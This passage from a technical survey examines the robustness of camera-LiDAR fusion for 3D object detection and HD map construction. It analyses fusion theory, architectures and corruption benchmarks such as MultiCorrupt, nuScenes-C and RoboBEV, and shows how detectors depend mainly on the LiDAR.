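Random errors partly cancel, but an attacker can choose the direction of the error. Suppose an attacker can shift one distance estimate by at most $\varepsilon$. The fused estimate then moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times that input's weight, which is $0.8\varepsilon$ through the LiDAR and $0.2\varepsilon$ through the camera. Equal weights would limit either attack to $\varepsilon/2$ but raise the clean variance to 1.25, which is worse than the LiDAR alone. An attacker who shifts both inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction moves the result by $w\varepsilon + (1-w)\varepsilon = \varepsilon$, so no choice of weights reduces the effect of this attack.

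### What protection requires

In this model, a second sensor protects against corruption if it measures the same quantity as the first sensor, it doesn't share that sensor's errors, and the weights adjust to the corruption actually present. A misaligned camera fails the first condition if it measures the distance to the car in the next lane. Its error is then a bias, which averaging passes on to the fused estimate in proportion to the camera's weight.

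The condition on the weights is hard to meet with only two sensors. If the LiDAR puts another car at 20 metres and the camera puts it at 40, the disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor to believe. The system needs a third measurement or a separate check on each sensor's health. Possenti and colleagues add that fusion can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A car in that state may still drive well without anyone knowing that it has lost its backup.

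Before building the fusion model, an engineer can estimate $L$, $C$ and $r$ from clean and corrupted recordings with known distances, and use them to calculate roughly how much a second sensor could help.

### Kim and Ghosh on single-source robustness

The averaging example assumes that both sensors measure one distance. Real sensors overlap only partly, and Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyse that case. Their target $y$ depends on three pieces of information:

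$$y = \beta_1^\top z_1 + \beta_2^\top z_2 + \beta_3^\top z_3$$

Only the first source contains $z_1$, only the second contains $z_2$, and both contain $z_3$. For a camera and a LiDAR, $z_1$ might be colour, $z_2$ depth, and $z_3$ whatever shows that an object is present. A linear fusion model can use $z_3$ from either source, with coefficients $g_1$ and $g_2$. On clean data it makes no error as long as $g_1+g_2=\beta_3$, however that sum is split between the two sources.

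How much of $z_3$ a model takes from each source affects its error when one source is corrupted. A model that takes nearly all of $z_3$ from the second source is accurate on clean data but fragile when that source fails. Training on clean data does not favour a more balanced model, because both have zero error. In this setting, high accuracy on clean data is therefore not evidence that a model is robust to the failure of a single source.

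To choose the split, Kim and Ghosh minimise the loss under the worse of the two single-source corruptions. If independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ affects every component of the corrupted source, that loss is

$$\sigma^2 \max\{\|\beta_1\|^2+\|g_1\|^2,\ \|\beta_2\|^2+\|g_2\|^2\}$$

Suppose the squared sizes of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are 1, 3 and 4. Splitting the shared information evenly between the sources gives a worst-case loss of $4\sigma^2$. The best split takes three quarters of it from the first source and gives a loss of $3.25\sigma^2$ whichever source fails. No split can replace information that only the corrupted source has, so losing the source with more information of its own already does more damage. That source should therefore carry less of the shared information.

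Adding noise to both sources at once during training is a common way to make models robust, but it leads to the even split. In this example, that split makes the worst-case loss 23% higher than necessary.

Kim and Ghosh also analyse a bounded attacker, using a linear classifier. They conclude that if the two sources' own contributions are reasonably balanced, training against attacks on both sources protects equally well against attacks on one. Their derivation supports a weaker claim, because under a joint attack a range of splits between the sources does equally well, for the same reason that $w$ cancelled out above. Training therefore does not favour the balanced split.

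They tested the idea on AVOD, a camera-LiDAR detector that averages features from the two sensors, using cars from KITTI. They added heavy random noise to the pixels or to the LiDAR coordinates, one sensor at a time, and reported the lower of the two scores. The table shows average precision for 3D boxes.

| Training of AVOD | Clean, easy cars | Worse sensor noisy, easy cars | Clean, moderate cars | Worse sensor noisy, moderate cars |
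|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.4 | 47.4 | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Noise on both sensors at once | 76.0 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Noise on one sensor, worst case | 76.3 | 71.7 | 67.1 | 62.1 |

On easy cars, noise in one sensor lowered the original model's accuracy by 29 points, while noise in the other lowered it by only about 2. This is the risky imbalance described in the theory. Training on the worse single-source corruption nearly removed the imbalance, with no real loss of clean accuracy on easy cars but a loss of 5.6 points on moderate ones.

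The theory was less accurate when Kim and Ghosh replaced averaging with a layer that learns which feature channels to mix. With that layer, noise on both sensors gave the better worst-case score on easy cars (74.2 against 68.2), but not on moderate ones. They did not test a LiDAR-only or camera-only version, so the results don't show whether the repaired model performs better than its clean sensor alone.

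These scores are now history. RoboDistill lost a much smaller share of its clean score, though on another dataset and with different noise.

### Where the linear model breaks down

A deep network combines features rather than finished distance estimates, and a small change in the input can cause a large change in those features. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues attacked a detector that averages three inputs: a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map from stereo cameras. The linear model predicts that corrupting one of three equal inputs moves the result by a third of the attack. Average precision for cars actually fell from 93.6 to between 3 and 13, depending on which input was attacked, while models that left out the attacked input scored above 90. This is probably because the attack was bounded in pixel values but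 not in features, so a third of a very large feature change was enough to outweigh the other two inputs.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* that fusion models were still usually more robust than single-sensor models when an attacker targeted one input.

Many newer models recalculate their weights for each input, which seems to meet the condition that weights respond to corruption. In *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) work out when this helps models that combine the outputs of separate classifiers. Their upper bound on the error includes the covariance between each modality's weight and its loss, which is zero when the weights are fixed. If the weights vary but keep the same average as the fixed ones, the bound is lower when each modality's weight falls as its loss rises, and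 higher when the two rise together.

In practice, the weights and losses are often only weakly correlated. On a task with food photos and text, Zhang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.16 to 0.40 in absolute value for standard uncertainty estimates on clean data. Their own method reached 0.50, and 0.74 under heavy noise, but they report only mild correlations on two datasets of colour and depth images.

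Learned weights can also shift towards the corrupted sensor, because the network computes them from the corrupted data. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers* shows this in a system that recognises emotions from speech, video and text.

Accuracy under attention-based fusion fell from 80.3% to 45.3% when the audio was noisy, which *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) attributes to large noisy features receiving more attention weight. An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Yang and colleagues tested a trained gate, a small network that sets the weights, and it kept car detection at only 42 to 57 under attack.

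*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for a method of fusing medical data. These guarantees depend on the reliability values the model has learned, and the paper states that they don't imply detection of every corruption. Cao and colleagues object that nobody can inspect the weights inside a fusion detector before deployment. If a model does expose its weights, an engineer can at least corrupt one sensor's data in a way that training didn't include and check whether that sensor's weight falls as its errors grow.

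## Choosing where in the model to combine the sensors

Where a detector combines sensor data affects how much damage a bad input can do, as does the weight it gives each sensor. For example, if only the LiDAR can propose objects, the detector can't find a car that the LiDAR missed, even with a perfect camera image.

### Attaching image features to LiDAR points

PointPainting, the early-fusion method, gives each LiDAR point the class scores of the pixel it lands on. PointAugmenting attaches image features instead, according to *Fully Sparse Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023). If a pedestrian returns only five LiDAR points, both methods therefore use image information from only five places on that pedestrian, however sharp the image is.

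In *TransFusion*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out two further weaknesses. The image features go straight into the LiDAR detector whatever their quality, so features from a dark image contaminate good LiDAR points. Matching points to pixels also depends entirely on calibration, so a small calibration error can give a point on a car the image features of the wall behind it.

Even among detectors of this kind, the loss of accuracy from corrupted images varies a lot. In the KITTI-C results that *Repair Before You Fuse* lists, Gaussian noise in the images lowers MVX-Net's average precision for cars from 78.6 to 70.5. EPNet's, which also adds image features to LiDAR points, drops only from 82.7 to 80.6.

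### Letting the LiDAR propose objects

Bai and colleagues designed their detector, TransFusion, to depend less on the camera image. It first computes how likely each square of the LiDAR's bird's-eye-view grid is to contain the centre of an object. The highest-scoring squares become object queries, feature vectors that each represent one candidate object. One layer of the network predicts a bounding box for each query from the LiDAR features alone.

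The next layer projects the box into the image and collects image features around it by attention. Attention scores each image cell by how well it matches the query, then sums the cells' features, weighted by those scores. If the calibration is slightly off, the model can still take features from the correct pixels nearby.

TransFusion still has its LiDAR boxes when the images are bad, but when the LiDAR data is bad, it may have no query where an object stands, and so nothing to refine with image features. Bai and colleagues added an option that also uses the image to choose queries, but it still needs usable LiDAR data because it places image features on the grid by matching them to LiDAR features.

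### Joining or exchanging feature maps

BEVFusion concatenates a camera vector and a LiDAR vector in every grid square, so it can detect an object from the camera even where the LiDAR returned no points. But the convolutional layers that follow have fixed weights, so they process vectors from a muddy lens the same way as vectors from a clean one.

DeepInteraction keeps camera and LiDAR features separate but repeatedly exchanges information between them through attention, starting early in the network. On clean data, this exchange adds detail to both sets of features. If one sensor is corrupted, it can also spread that sensor's noise into the good sensor's features before the model has detected anything.

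### Parallel branches and shared tokens

SparseFusion runs a camera detector and a LiDAR detector side by side, converts the camera's candidate objects into LiDAR coordinates, and combines both sets of candidates with a small attention layer. It can keep a camera candidate even if the LiDAR detector found nothing there. *SparseFusion* (2023) also describes modules that transfer information between the sensors before either detector runs, so the branches aren't fully independent.

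*Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CMT, a detector that turns every image cell and every LiDAR grid square into a token, a feature vector with its position encoded. An image cell's distance is unknown, so its position code covers a series of points along its line of sight. The model combines all the tokens in one list, and its object queries attend to the whole list. Because these queries start from learned 3D positions rather than from LiDAR detections, they can still use the camera tokens if the LiDAR tokens are lost.

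CMT can work without LiDAR only if it is trained suitably. After normal training, it scored 0.0 mAP with cameras alone. When Yan and colleagues hid one modality in some of the training samples, it scored 38.3. BEVFusion scored 32 with the same training, so most of CMT's ability to work without LiDAR came from the training. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding* (2024), which presents the rival detector MEFormer, attributes the remaining drop, from 70.3 with both sensors to 38.3 with cameras alone, to CMT's inability to work out geometry from images. But a camera-only version of CMT reaches just 40.6, so most of the drop reflects the limits of this design when it uses only cameras.

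### Merging finished detections

The practical case for late fusion is strong. A corrupted image can't change the LiDAR detector's boxes, and engineers can test, replace or switch off either detector separately. They also know from the start how well each sensor performs alone, a baseline that most fusion papers lack. The merging step can be more than a fixed rule. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe CLOCs, which pairs the camera's 2D boxes with the LiDAR's 3D boxes and uses the pairs to refine each detection's confidence.

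The drawback is that each detector discards its weak evidence before the outputs are merged. A distant cyclist may return three LiDAR points and appear as a small smudge in the image. Neither detector reports anything, although the two clues together might have been enough for a detection. In Cao and colleagues' test, both detectors missed 31.2% of objects, and no rule for merging outputs could have recovered them. A rule that accepts a detection from either sensor also accepts false detections from a faulty one.

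The label "late fusion" doesn't guarantee independence either. Bai and colleagues list Frustum PointNet among the methods that fuse results, while Beemelmanns and colleagues call it early fusion. Frustum PointNet uses 2D camera detections to decide where to search the point cloud, so it can't detect an object that the camera misses, however many LiDAR points the object has.

A recent compromise is to keep several complete branches and choose between them for each object. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a camera branch, a LiDAR branch and a fused branch. A small network, the router, sends each query to one branch based on the features around the query and the overall scene. On clean data, the fused branch alone scored 70.7 mAP, three branches without the router scored 52.4, and the full system scored 71.1. Keeping the sensors apart therefore lowered accuracy unless the router chose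 a branch for each object. The comparison didn't include corrupted data, so it doesn't show how much the router helps under corruption.

### Five detectors under ten corruptions

Beemelmanns and colleagues' MultiCorrupt benchmark tests five of these designs, all of which combine features inside the network, so it does not cover late fusion. The LiDAR tests delete 70%, 80% or 90% of the points at random, or cut the scanner's 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4. The missing-camera test drops each camera's frames with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%. The table gives the percentage of its NDS on clean data that each detector keeps, averaged over the three severities.

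| | BEVFusion | TransFusion | DeepInteraction | SparseFusion | CMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera only** | | | | | |
| Brightness | 96.7 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| Darkness | 96.9 | 98.8 | 92.9 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| Missing cameras | 97.4 | 98.5 | 84.2 | 95.4 | 97.4 |
| **LiDAR only** | | | | | |
| Fewer points | 87.2 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| Fewer beams | 67.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 68.9 | 78.6 |
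| **Both sensors** | | | | | |
| Fog | 75.2 | 75.4 | 58.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| Snow | 77.4 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| Motion blur | 86.6 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Spatial misalignment | 70.5 | 68.5 | 73.1 | 71.4 | 80.9 |
| Temporal misalignment | 74.2 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| **Mean** | 83.0 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 83.4 | 86.5 |

These detectors date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones score higher. Zhao and colleagues report 69.2 mAP for SARFusion in the simulated fog of nuScenes-C, compared with 61.4 for CMT and 54.1 for BEVFusion. The table is still useful for comparing designs.

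LiDAR appears to be the dominant sensor in all five detectors. Cutting LiDAR beams harms every detector far more than deleting points at random, even though it leaves more of the points (roughly 50%, 25% and 12.5%). This is probably because random deletion thins out every object, while missing beams leave wide gaps that can hide a small object completely.

TransFusion's results reflect its design most clearly. It keeps the most performance in all three camera tests and the least in both LiDAR tests, as expected of a model whose queries come from LiDAR. In a separate test with only one LiDAR beam left, *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* likewise reports a lower score for TransFusion (4.7 mAP) than for BEVFusion (11.3 mAP). TransFusion's design therefore suits a vehicle whose cameras often get dirty but whose LiDAR rarely fails, and is a poor choice if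 the LiDAR is less reliable than the cameras.

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute DeepInteraction's low average to its early exchange of features. The missing-camera row supports this, since DeepInteraction uses the same image network and image size as TransFusion but loses far more. The fog result is less convincing, because on nuScenes-C DeepInteraction scores 54.8 mAP in fog, slightly above BEVFusion. The tested model may also have been faulty, since its NDS on clean data was 69.09, while its designers reported 72.6.

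The explanations for the other three designs are weaker. SparseFusion keeps only 0.4 points more than BEVFusion on average, and less when cameras are missing, although its parallel branches are supposed to limit the damage from a bad sensor. TransFusion loses more than BEVFusion under spatial misalignment, although BEVFusion is supposed to be especially sensitive to it because it relies on calibration early. CMT has the best average even though it treats both sensors equally, as DeepInteraction does. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to CMT's separate tokens and to its training with missing modalities, and say the effect of this training on other architectures needs more study.

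### Does robustness follow clean accuracy?

The most accurate model on clean data is not always the most robust, so choosing an architecture means considering robustness separately. Dong and colleagues concluded in 2023 that accuracy and robustness largely go together, but *MSC-Bench* reports only a weak relation. IS-Fusion, which combines features for the whole scene and for individual objects, has the best clean score but keeps much less of it than CMT does when sensor data is corrupted.

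Dong and colleagues' claim is about accuracy under corruption, while the MSC-Bench finding is about the share of clean accuracy that remains under corruption. Multiplying that share by the clean score gives the accuracy under corruption, shown in the last column.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Share kept | NDS under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-Fusion | 74.00 | 62.10% | 46.0 |
| SparseFusion | 73.15 | 60.11% | 44.0 |
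| CMT | 72.90 | 67.17% | 49.0 |
| BEVFusion | 71.44 | 54.88% | 39.2 |
| TransFusion | 70.84 | 60.12% | 42.6 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.09 | 59.01% | 40.8 |

The three most accurate detectors on clean data are also the three most accurate under corruption, though in a different order. Clean accuracy is therefore a rough guide. A buyer relying on it would have chosen IS-Fusion, which scores 3 points below CMT on corrupted data, and would have ranked BEVFusion above TransFusion, even though TransFusion is more accurate under corruption. Larger differences in clean accuracy are a more reliable guide to which detector will do better on corrupted data. MambaFusion, by Narayanan and colleagues, leads BEVFusion by about 6 points on clean data and by about 7 on nuScenes-C.

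MSC-Bench also shows why tests should include combined faults. Losing cameras or losing some of the LiDAR's echoes had little effect alone, but the two together lowered detection scores substantially.

Map construction gives the strongest evidence against relying on clean accuracy. Of the map models in MSC-Bench, HIMap has the best clean score but the lowest retention. It leads MapTR by nearly 12 points on clean data but by only about 2.4 under corruption.

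The lead disappears in an earlier benchmark, MapBench. In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested 31 map models and variants. Among single-sensor models, those with higher clean accuracy were generally more robust. For example, training the camera-only MapTR for longer raised its clean score from 50.3 to 58.7, and its score under corruption rose in proportion, staying at 49.3% of the clean score.

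Their two fusion models did not follow this pattern. HIMap and MapTR averaged 31.8 and 32.5 mAP over twelve of the thirteen fault conditions. The thirteenth, which removes all camera images, is left out because the paper's text and table give different scores for HIMap. HIMap did much better with faulty LiDAR data, scoring 58.3 against MapTR's 41.5 when the LiDAR picked up another scanner's pulses. But when cameras crashed, HIMap fell to 28.3, while MapTR scored 39.1.

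When its cameras crash, the fused HIMap scores lower than the LiDAR-only version, which scores 44.3 from a single scan. A car with crashed cameras would therefore do better to switch to it. Hao and colleagues conclude that fused models are consistently more robust than single-sensor ones, but they compare models with the same fault. The fused HIMap does beat a camera-only HIMap with crashed cameras, which scores 19.4, but the relevant comparison is with a model that uses the working LiDAR.

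HIMap's weakness also depends on the particular trained model and test. In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained HIMap and MapTR and tested them on thirteen of MSC-Bench's sixteen corruptions. The two almost tied, with HIMap keeping 67.7% and MapTR 69.5%.

### Changing only the fusion design

CMT's first place in both detection benchmarks may not be due to its fusion design, because its image network, image size and training also differ from those of the other detectors. The image network alone can make a large difference. In MapBench, Hao and colleagues replaced the image network in two camera-only map models with a stronger one, and the share of accuracy the models kept rose by 5.6 and 7.6 points. By comparison, CMT leads the next-best detector in MSC-Bench by 5.1 points. To isolate the effect of the fusion design,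 researchers have to change it while keeping the rest of the model and its training the same.

Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *SB-BEVFusion*. They froze BEVFusion's camera and LiDAR networks, changed only how the model combines the two BEV grids, and tested each version on five of MultiCorrupt's corruption types. Averaging the two grids kept 76.8% of clean NDS, taking the larger value at each position kept 75.9%, and attention kept 75.4%. The original concatenation kept 74.9%, but unlike the other three, it was not trained on single-sensor samples.

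Essl and colleagues chose averaging as the best method, but it ranks first partly because its score on clean data is lower. By average NDS under corruption, averaging comes third at 53.2, behind taking the larger value (53.8) and attention (53.6) and ahead of concatenation (52.7). With fixed sensor networks, the choice among these four methods changed the average by about one point.

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* describes a more thorough redesign, which gained more. It keeps BEVFusion's sensor networks but separates features common to both sensors from those only one provides. It then feeds them to three subnetworks, suited to a bad camera, a bad LiDAR or both, and weights their outputs for each input. Accuracy under corruption improved by nearly 4 points and clean mAP by one point, raising the share of clean mAP kept under corruption from 77.4%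 to 81.7%. This is good evidence that architecture matters in its own right, because the model trains on clean data only and so corrupted training data can't explain the gain.

Hao and colleagues tested a new fusion module, data augmentation and modality dropout for map construction, both separately and together. The module lets camera and LiDAR features exchange information through attention. The table shows what percentage of its accuracy on clean data each model kept when the data was corrupted.

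| | MapTR | HIMap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.5 | 67.7 |
| New fusion module only | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Data augmentation only | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Modality dropout only | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| All three | 79.1 | 82.0 |

The same fusion module made HIMap more robust and MapTR less robust, at least by this measure. MapTR's clean accuracy rose enough, however, that its accuracy under corruption still improved slightly. For MapTR, the gains from applying the three changes separately total less than one point, but applying them together adds nearly ten. A fusion design that looks useless after ordinary training may therefore do well with modality dropout, so a fair comparison of two architectures requires training both the way the final system will be trained.

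## Testing with one sensor degraded or missing

Single-source corruption is the most favourable case for fusion, because one sensor still delivers good data. Under Yu and colleagues' two tests, fusion should clearly outperform a single sensor on clean data and, with one sensor corrupted, at least match the clean sensor alone. Most of the results below come from detectors published in 2022 and 2023. Later models score higher, but in 2026 Essl and colleagues still describe BEV fusion as deteriorating substantially when camera or LiDAR data are missing or corrupted.

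### Bad images, good LiDAR data

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) ran Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion on nuScenes alongside the two baselines that the tests need, its camera-only and LiDAR-only versions. They did not retrain any of the three. To imitate soiled lenses, they blurred the camera images inside the outlines of dirt patches taken from a dataset of soiled cameras.

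On clean data, the fused detector scores 68.5 mAP, compared with 64.7 for LiDAR alone and 35.6 for cameras alone. With soiled lenses, the camera-only detector drops to 20.9, while the fused detector drops only to 65.7. The dirt removes most of the benefit of adding cameras, but the fused detector still scores one point higher than LiDAR alone.

Darkness does. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, which calls its benchmark RoboBEV, degrades the images for the same detector and leaves the LiDAR data alone. It omits fog and snow from this comparison, since they would affect the LiDAR too. The LiDAR-only version has an NDS of 69.28, and the fused version scores:

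| Camera images | Fused NDS | Compared with LiDAR alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.38 | +2.10 |
| Reduced colour depth | 70.44 | +1.16 |
| Too bright | 70.18 | +0.90 |
| Motion blur | 69.77 | +0.49 |
| Some cameras crashed | 69.63 | +0.35 |
| Dark | 67.87 | −1.41 |

Each row averages three severity levels, so the darkest one probably lowers the score by more than 1.4 points. When the researchers set every pixel to zero, as if all six cameras had failed, the fused detector scored 68.02, slightly more than it did with dark images. Its mAP was 62.5, about 2 points below LiDAR alone. A car with no working cameras would therefore detect objects slightly better if it switched to the LiDAR-only version.

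Results are similar when the images contain random noise. In Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C results, Gaussian noise, which adds a random error to every pixel, lowers TransFusion's score by about 2 mAP (66.38 to 64.52) and BEVFusion's by about 4 (68.45 to 64.44). Both stay well above the LiDAR-only CenterPoint, at 59.28. BEVFusion's own LiDAR-only version is a stricter baseline, scoring 64.7 in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Compared with that, BEVFusion scores 0.2 points lower under Gaussian noise, 0.4 lower under impulse noise and 1.1 higher under uniform noise. The noisy cameras therefore add little, and since these figures average five severities, the worst noise probably makes fusion less accurate than LiDAR alone.

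Two other fusion models fail more clearly. FUTR3D drops from 64.17 to 54.96 mAP under Gaussian image noise, which is below even CenterPoint. On KITTI-C, Focals Conv scores slightly above the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN's 84.39 AP for cars without noise, but drops to between 80.8 and 83.4 under all three kinds of image noise.

### Missing cameras

Yu and colleagues built two benchmarks, nuScenes-R and Waymo-R, from nuScenes and Waymo recordings. To test missing cameras, they black out one camera at a time, because a camera is small enough to be covered completely. They also black out every camera except the front one, because some patrol and delivery robots carry only a front camera. The table gives mAP on nuScenes-R. The score to beat is 56.8, from CenterPoint, which uses no cameras.

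| | Clean | Front camera missing | Only front camera left | Mud on lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 25.8 | 3.3 | 14.3 |
| PointAugmenting (fusion) | 46.9 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 |
| MVX-Net (fusion) | 61.0 | 47.8 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| TransFusion (fusion) | 66.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.5 |

PointAugmenting scores 10 points lower than CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, on clean data. MVX-Net does better than CenterPoint on clean data but worse when it loses any one of its six cameras, even though its LiDAR data are still perfect. Losing a corner camera lowers its score to between 53.6 and 55.2, and with only the front camera left it scores less than a third of what CenterPoint does.

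MVX-Net attaches image features to LiDAR data, so when five cameras go black, most of the LiDAR data carry features computed from black images. This can't fully explain MVX-Net's drop in score, because PointAugmenting does the same and keeps two thirds of its score. The dataset also matters, since MVX-Net loses only 5.4 points on Waymo-R when just the front camera is working.

TransFusion loses just 2.5 points in the same test. Yu and colleagues suspect the loss is small because TransFusion gains little from its cameras, which add only 1.5 NDS on clean nuScenes data. A detector that ignored its cameras would get a perfect retention score on every camera test. Results for camera corruption are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the cameras contribute on clean data.

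### Thinned or noisy LiDAR data

The best evidence for fusion comes from tests in which the LiDAR data are degraded but still cover the whole scene. Kumar and colleagues removed LiDAR points at random, kept the images clean, and reported scores as mean average precision (mAP).

| LiDAR points removed | 0% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
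| Fused | 68.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 59.1 | 50.1 |
| Clean cameras alone | 35.6 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 35.6 |

Fusion's lead over LiDAR alone grows from 3.8 points to 16. With 90% of the LiDAR returns removed, the fused detector still scores 14.5 points higher than clean cameras alone. Neither sensor performs well alone at that stage, but together they recover almost three quarters of the original score.

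Removing points at random does only mild damage, though, as the MultiCorrupt results showed. Kumar and colleagues intend it to imitate fog and rain, but real fog and rain remove distant points first and also degrade the cameras.

Fusion also helps when the LiDAR point positions are noisy, with some exceptions. On nuScenes-C, Gaussian noise in the LiDAR coordinates reduces CenterPoint's mAP from 59.28 to 45.79 and BEVFusion's from 68.45 to 60.64. BEVFusion's drop is a little over half of CenterPoint's, and its score with noise is still far above the 41.65 that BEVFormer, the best camera-only detector in the benchmark, reaches on clean data. As before, some of BEVFusion's advantage over CenterPoint may come from its better LiDAR network.

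KITTI-C shows how much the LiDAR network can matter. Under the same kind of noise, the fusion detector Focals Conv loses less than 4 points and the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN loses 19, but the other fusion detector, EPNet, loses 22 and the LiDAR-only PointPillars loses less than 4. Cameras are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting this noise. Comparing fusion models with clean cameras doesn't help here either, because the best camera-only detector on KITTI-C scores 11.49, so a fusion model could lose most of its accuracy and still score higher.

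### Objects and regions the LiDAR can't see

Fusion does much worse when the LiDAR returns nothing from an object or a whole part of the scene. Yu and colleagues simulate three such cases. They delete all the points on about half of the objects, as can happen with dark, wet cars. They restrict the LiDAR to the front 180° or 120°, because some production vehicles have a single forward-facing scanner, while the data-collection car had 360° coverage. They also remove the LiDAR data completely, to simulate a hardware fault. The camera images stay clean, so the baseline is the 34.9 mAP of DETR3D, a camera-only detector.

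| | Clean | Half the objects without points | Front 180° only | Front 120° only | No LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.8 | 28.4 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 0 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 21.3 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 34.6 | 29.3 | 20.3 | 0 |

In every column after the first, every fusion model in the table scores lower than clean cameras alone. TransFusion comes closest, scoring 34.6 when half the objects lose their lidar points.

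TransFusion's 34.6 is about half of 66.9, roughly what one would expect if it missed all the affected objects and detected the others as before. CenterPoint, which uses no cameras, also drops by half. If TransFusion had detected the affected objects as well as DETR3D does from images, it would have scored around 50. On Waymo-R, TransFusion falls from 66.7 to 32.7 and CenterPoint from 66.0 to 32.1. The images make almost no difference, even though the missing cars are plainly visible in them.

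The other detector called BEVFusion does somewhat better, scoring 39.2 compared with 67.9 on clean data, and so passes this test. Its designers, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), report that the camera stream largely compensates for missing object points. But their own test was milder, removing points from only half of the objects in half of the frames, or about a quarter of all objects.

Cameras help BEVFusion and TransFusion recognise an object that the LiDAR has partly captured, but rarely help them find one it has missed. Local cutout, a nuScenes-C corruption, removes only part of the points on each object. It lowers mAP by 10.9 for CenterPoint, 5.0 for the nuScenes-C version of BEVFusion and 3.1 for TransFusion.

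Restricting the LiDAR's field of view produces the same pattern. With only the front 120°, a third of the full circle, TransFusion keeps a little less than a third of its score. It detects almost nothing outside the LiDAR's view, although six cameras cover the whole surroundings. A manufacturer that trains a detector on 360° LiDAR data and then sells cars with only a forward-facing LiDAR can't rely on the cameras to detect objects to the sides and rear.

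RoboBEV found an even steeper loss with only the front 90° of lidar data. BEVFusion dropped to 7.9 mAP, against 35.6 for its camera-only version, and TransFusion dropped to 3.4. A 90° view is a quarter of the full circle, but both models kept far less than a quarter of their full-view scores. TransFusion's fall from 20.3 at 120° to 3.4 at 90° is also suspiciously large, so the two benchmarks may have cut the field of view differently.

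Fusion models fail most clearly when they lose LiDAR completely. All three fusion models that Yu and colleagues tested without LiDAR scored zero, as did every model in RoboBEV, including Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion. BEVFusion's design should let it detect objects from camera features alone, but it can't do so after training on complete data. Recent models can still detect objects without LiDAR if their training prepares them for its loss. Narayanan and colleagues' MambaFusion, trained with modality dropout, keeps 67.3% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras.

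### NDS can hide a missing sensor

The choice of metric greatly affects these results. With the LiDAR restricted to 120°, TransFusion scores below DETR3D on mAP (20.3 to 34.9) but above it on NDS (45.8 to 43.4). Half of NDS rewards accurate boxes, so a detector that uses good LiDAR data to place objects in front of the car precisely can score well even if it misses everything behind the car.

In a more extreme example from RoboBEV, BEVFusion has an NDS of 33.4 with an mAP of only 7.9, and nearly nine tenths of that NDS comes from box accuracy. TransFusion has less than half the mAP, at 3.4, but a higher NDS, at 34.7. For tests that remove a sensor or part of its view, mAP is the safer measure, and recall in the affected region would be better still.

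### The dominant sensor

Most of these results make sense if the detectors depend mainly on LiDAR, because such a detector loses little accuracy when camera data is bad and much more when LiDAR data is missing. The three fusion detectors in nuScenes-C show a trade-off between tolerating camera faults and tolerating LiDAR faults. The table gives the mAP that each one loses to Gaussian noise.

| | Noise in the images | Noise in the LiDAR data |
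|---|---|---|
| FUTR3D | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| BEVFusion | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| TransFusion | 1.9 | 11.3 |

The three models rank in exactly opposite order in the two columns, which Dong and colleagues attribute to how much each model relies on each sensor. This reliance changes where each model is weak, but none of the three is robust in general. Even FUTR3D, which uses its cameras most, scores only 26.3 when the LiDAR loses part of its field of view, well below a camera-only detector with clean input.

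The averaging example showed the same pattern with the LiDAR weight fixed at 0.8. A neural network can do even worse, because an empty point cloud is unlike anything in its training data. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that TransFusion also depends on the LiDAR by design, because its candidate objects come from the LiDAR.

Training probably strengthens the imbalance. LiDAR measures distance directly, and the detection task rewards accurate distance, so a network is likely to learn from the point cloud first. RoboBEV suggests that LiDAR features come to dominate in this way during training. This would explain why Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion relies so much more on LiDAR than on cameras, even though its design treats the two BEV grids alike.

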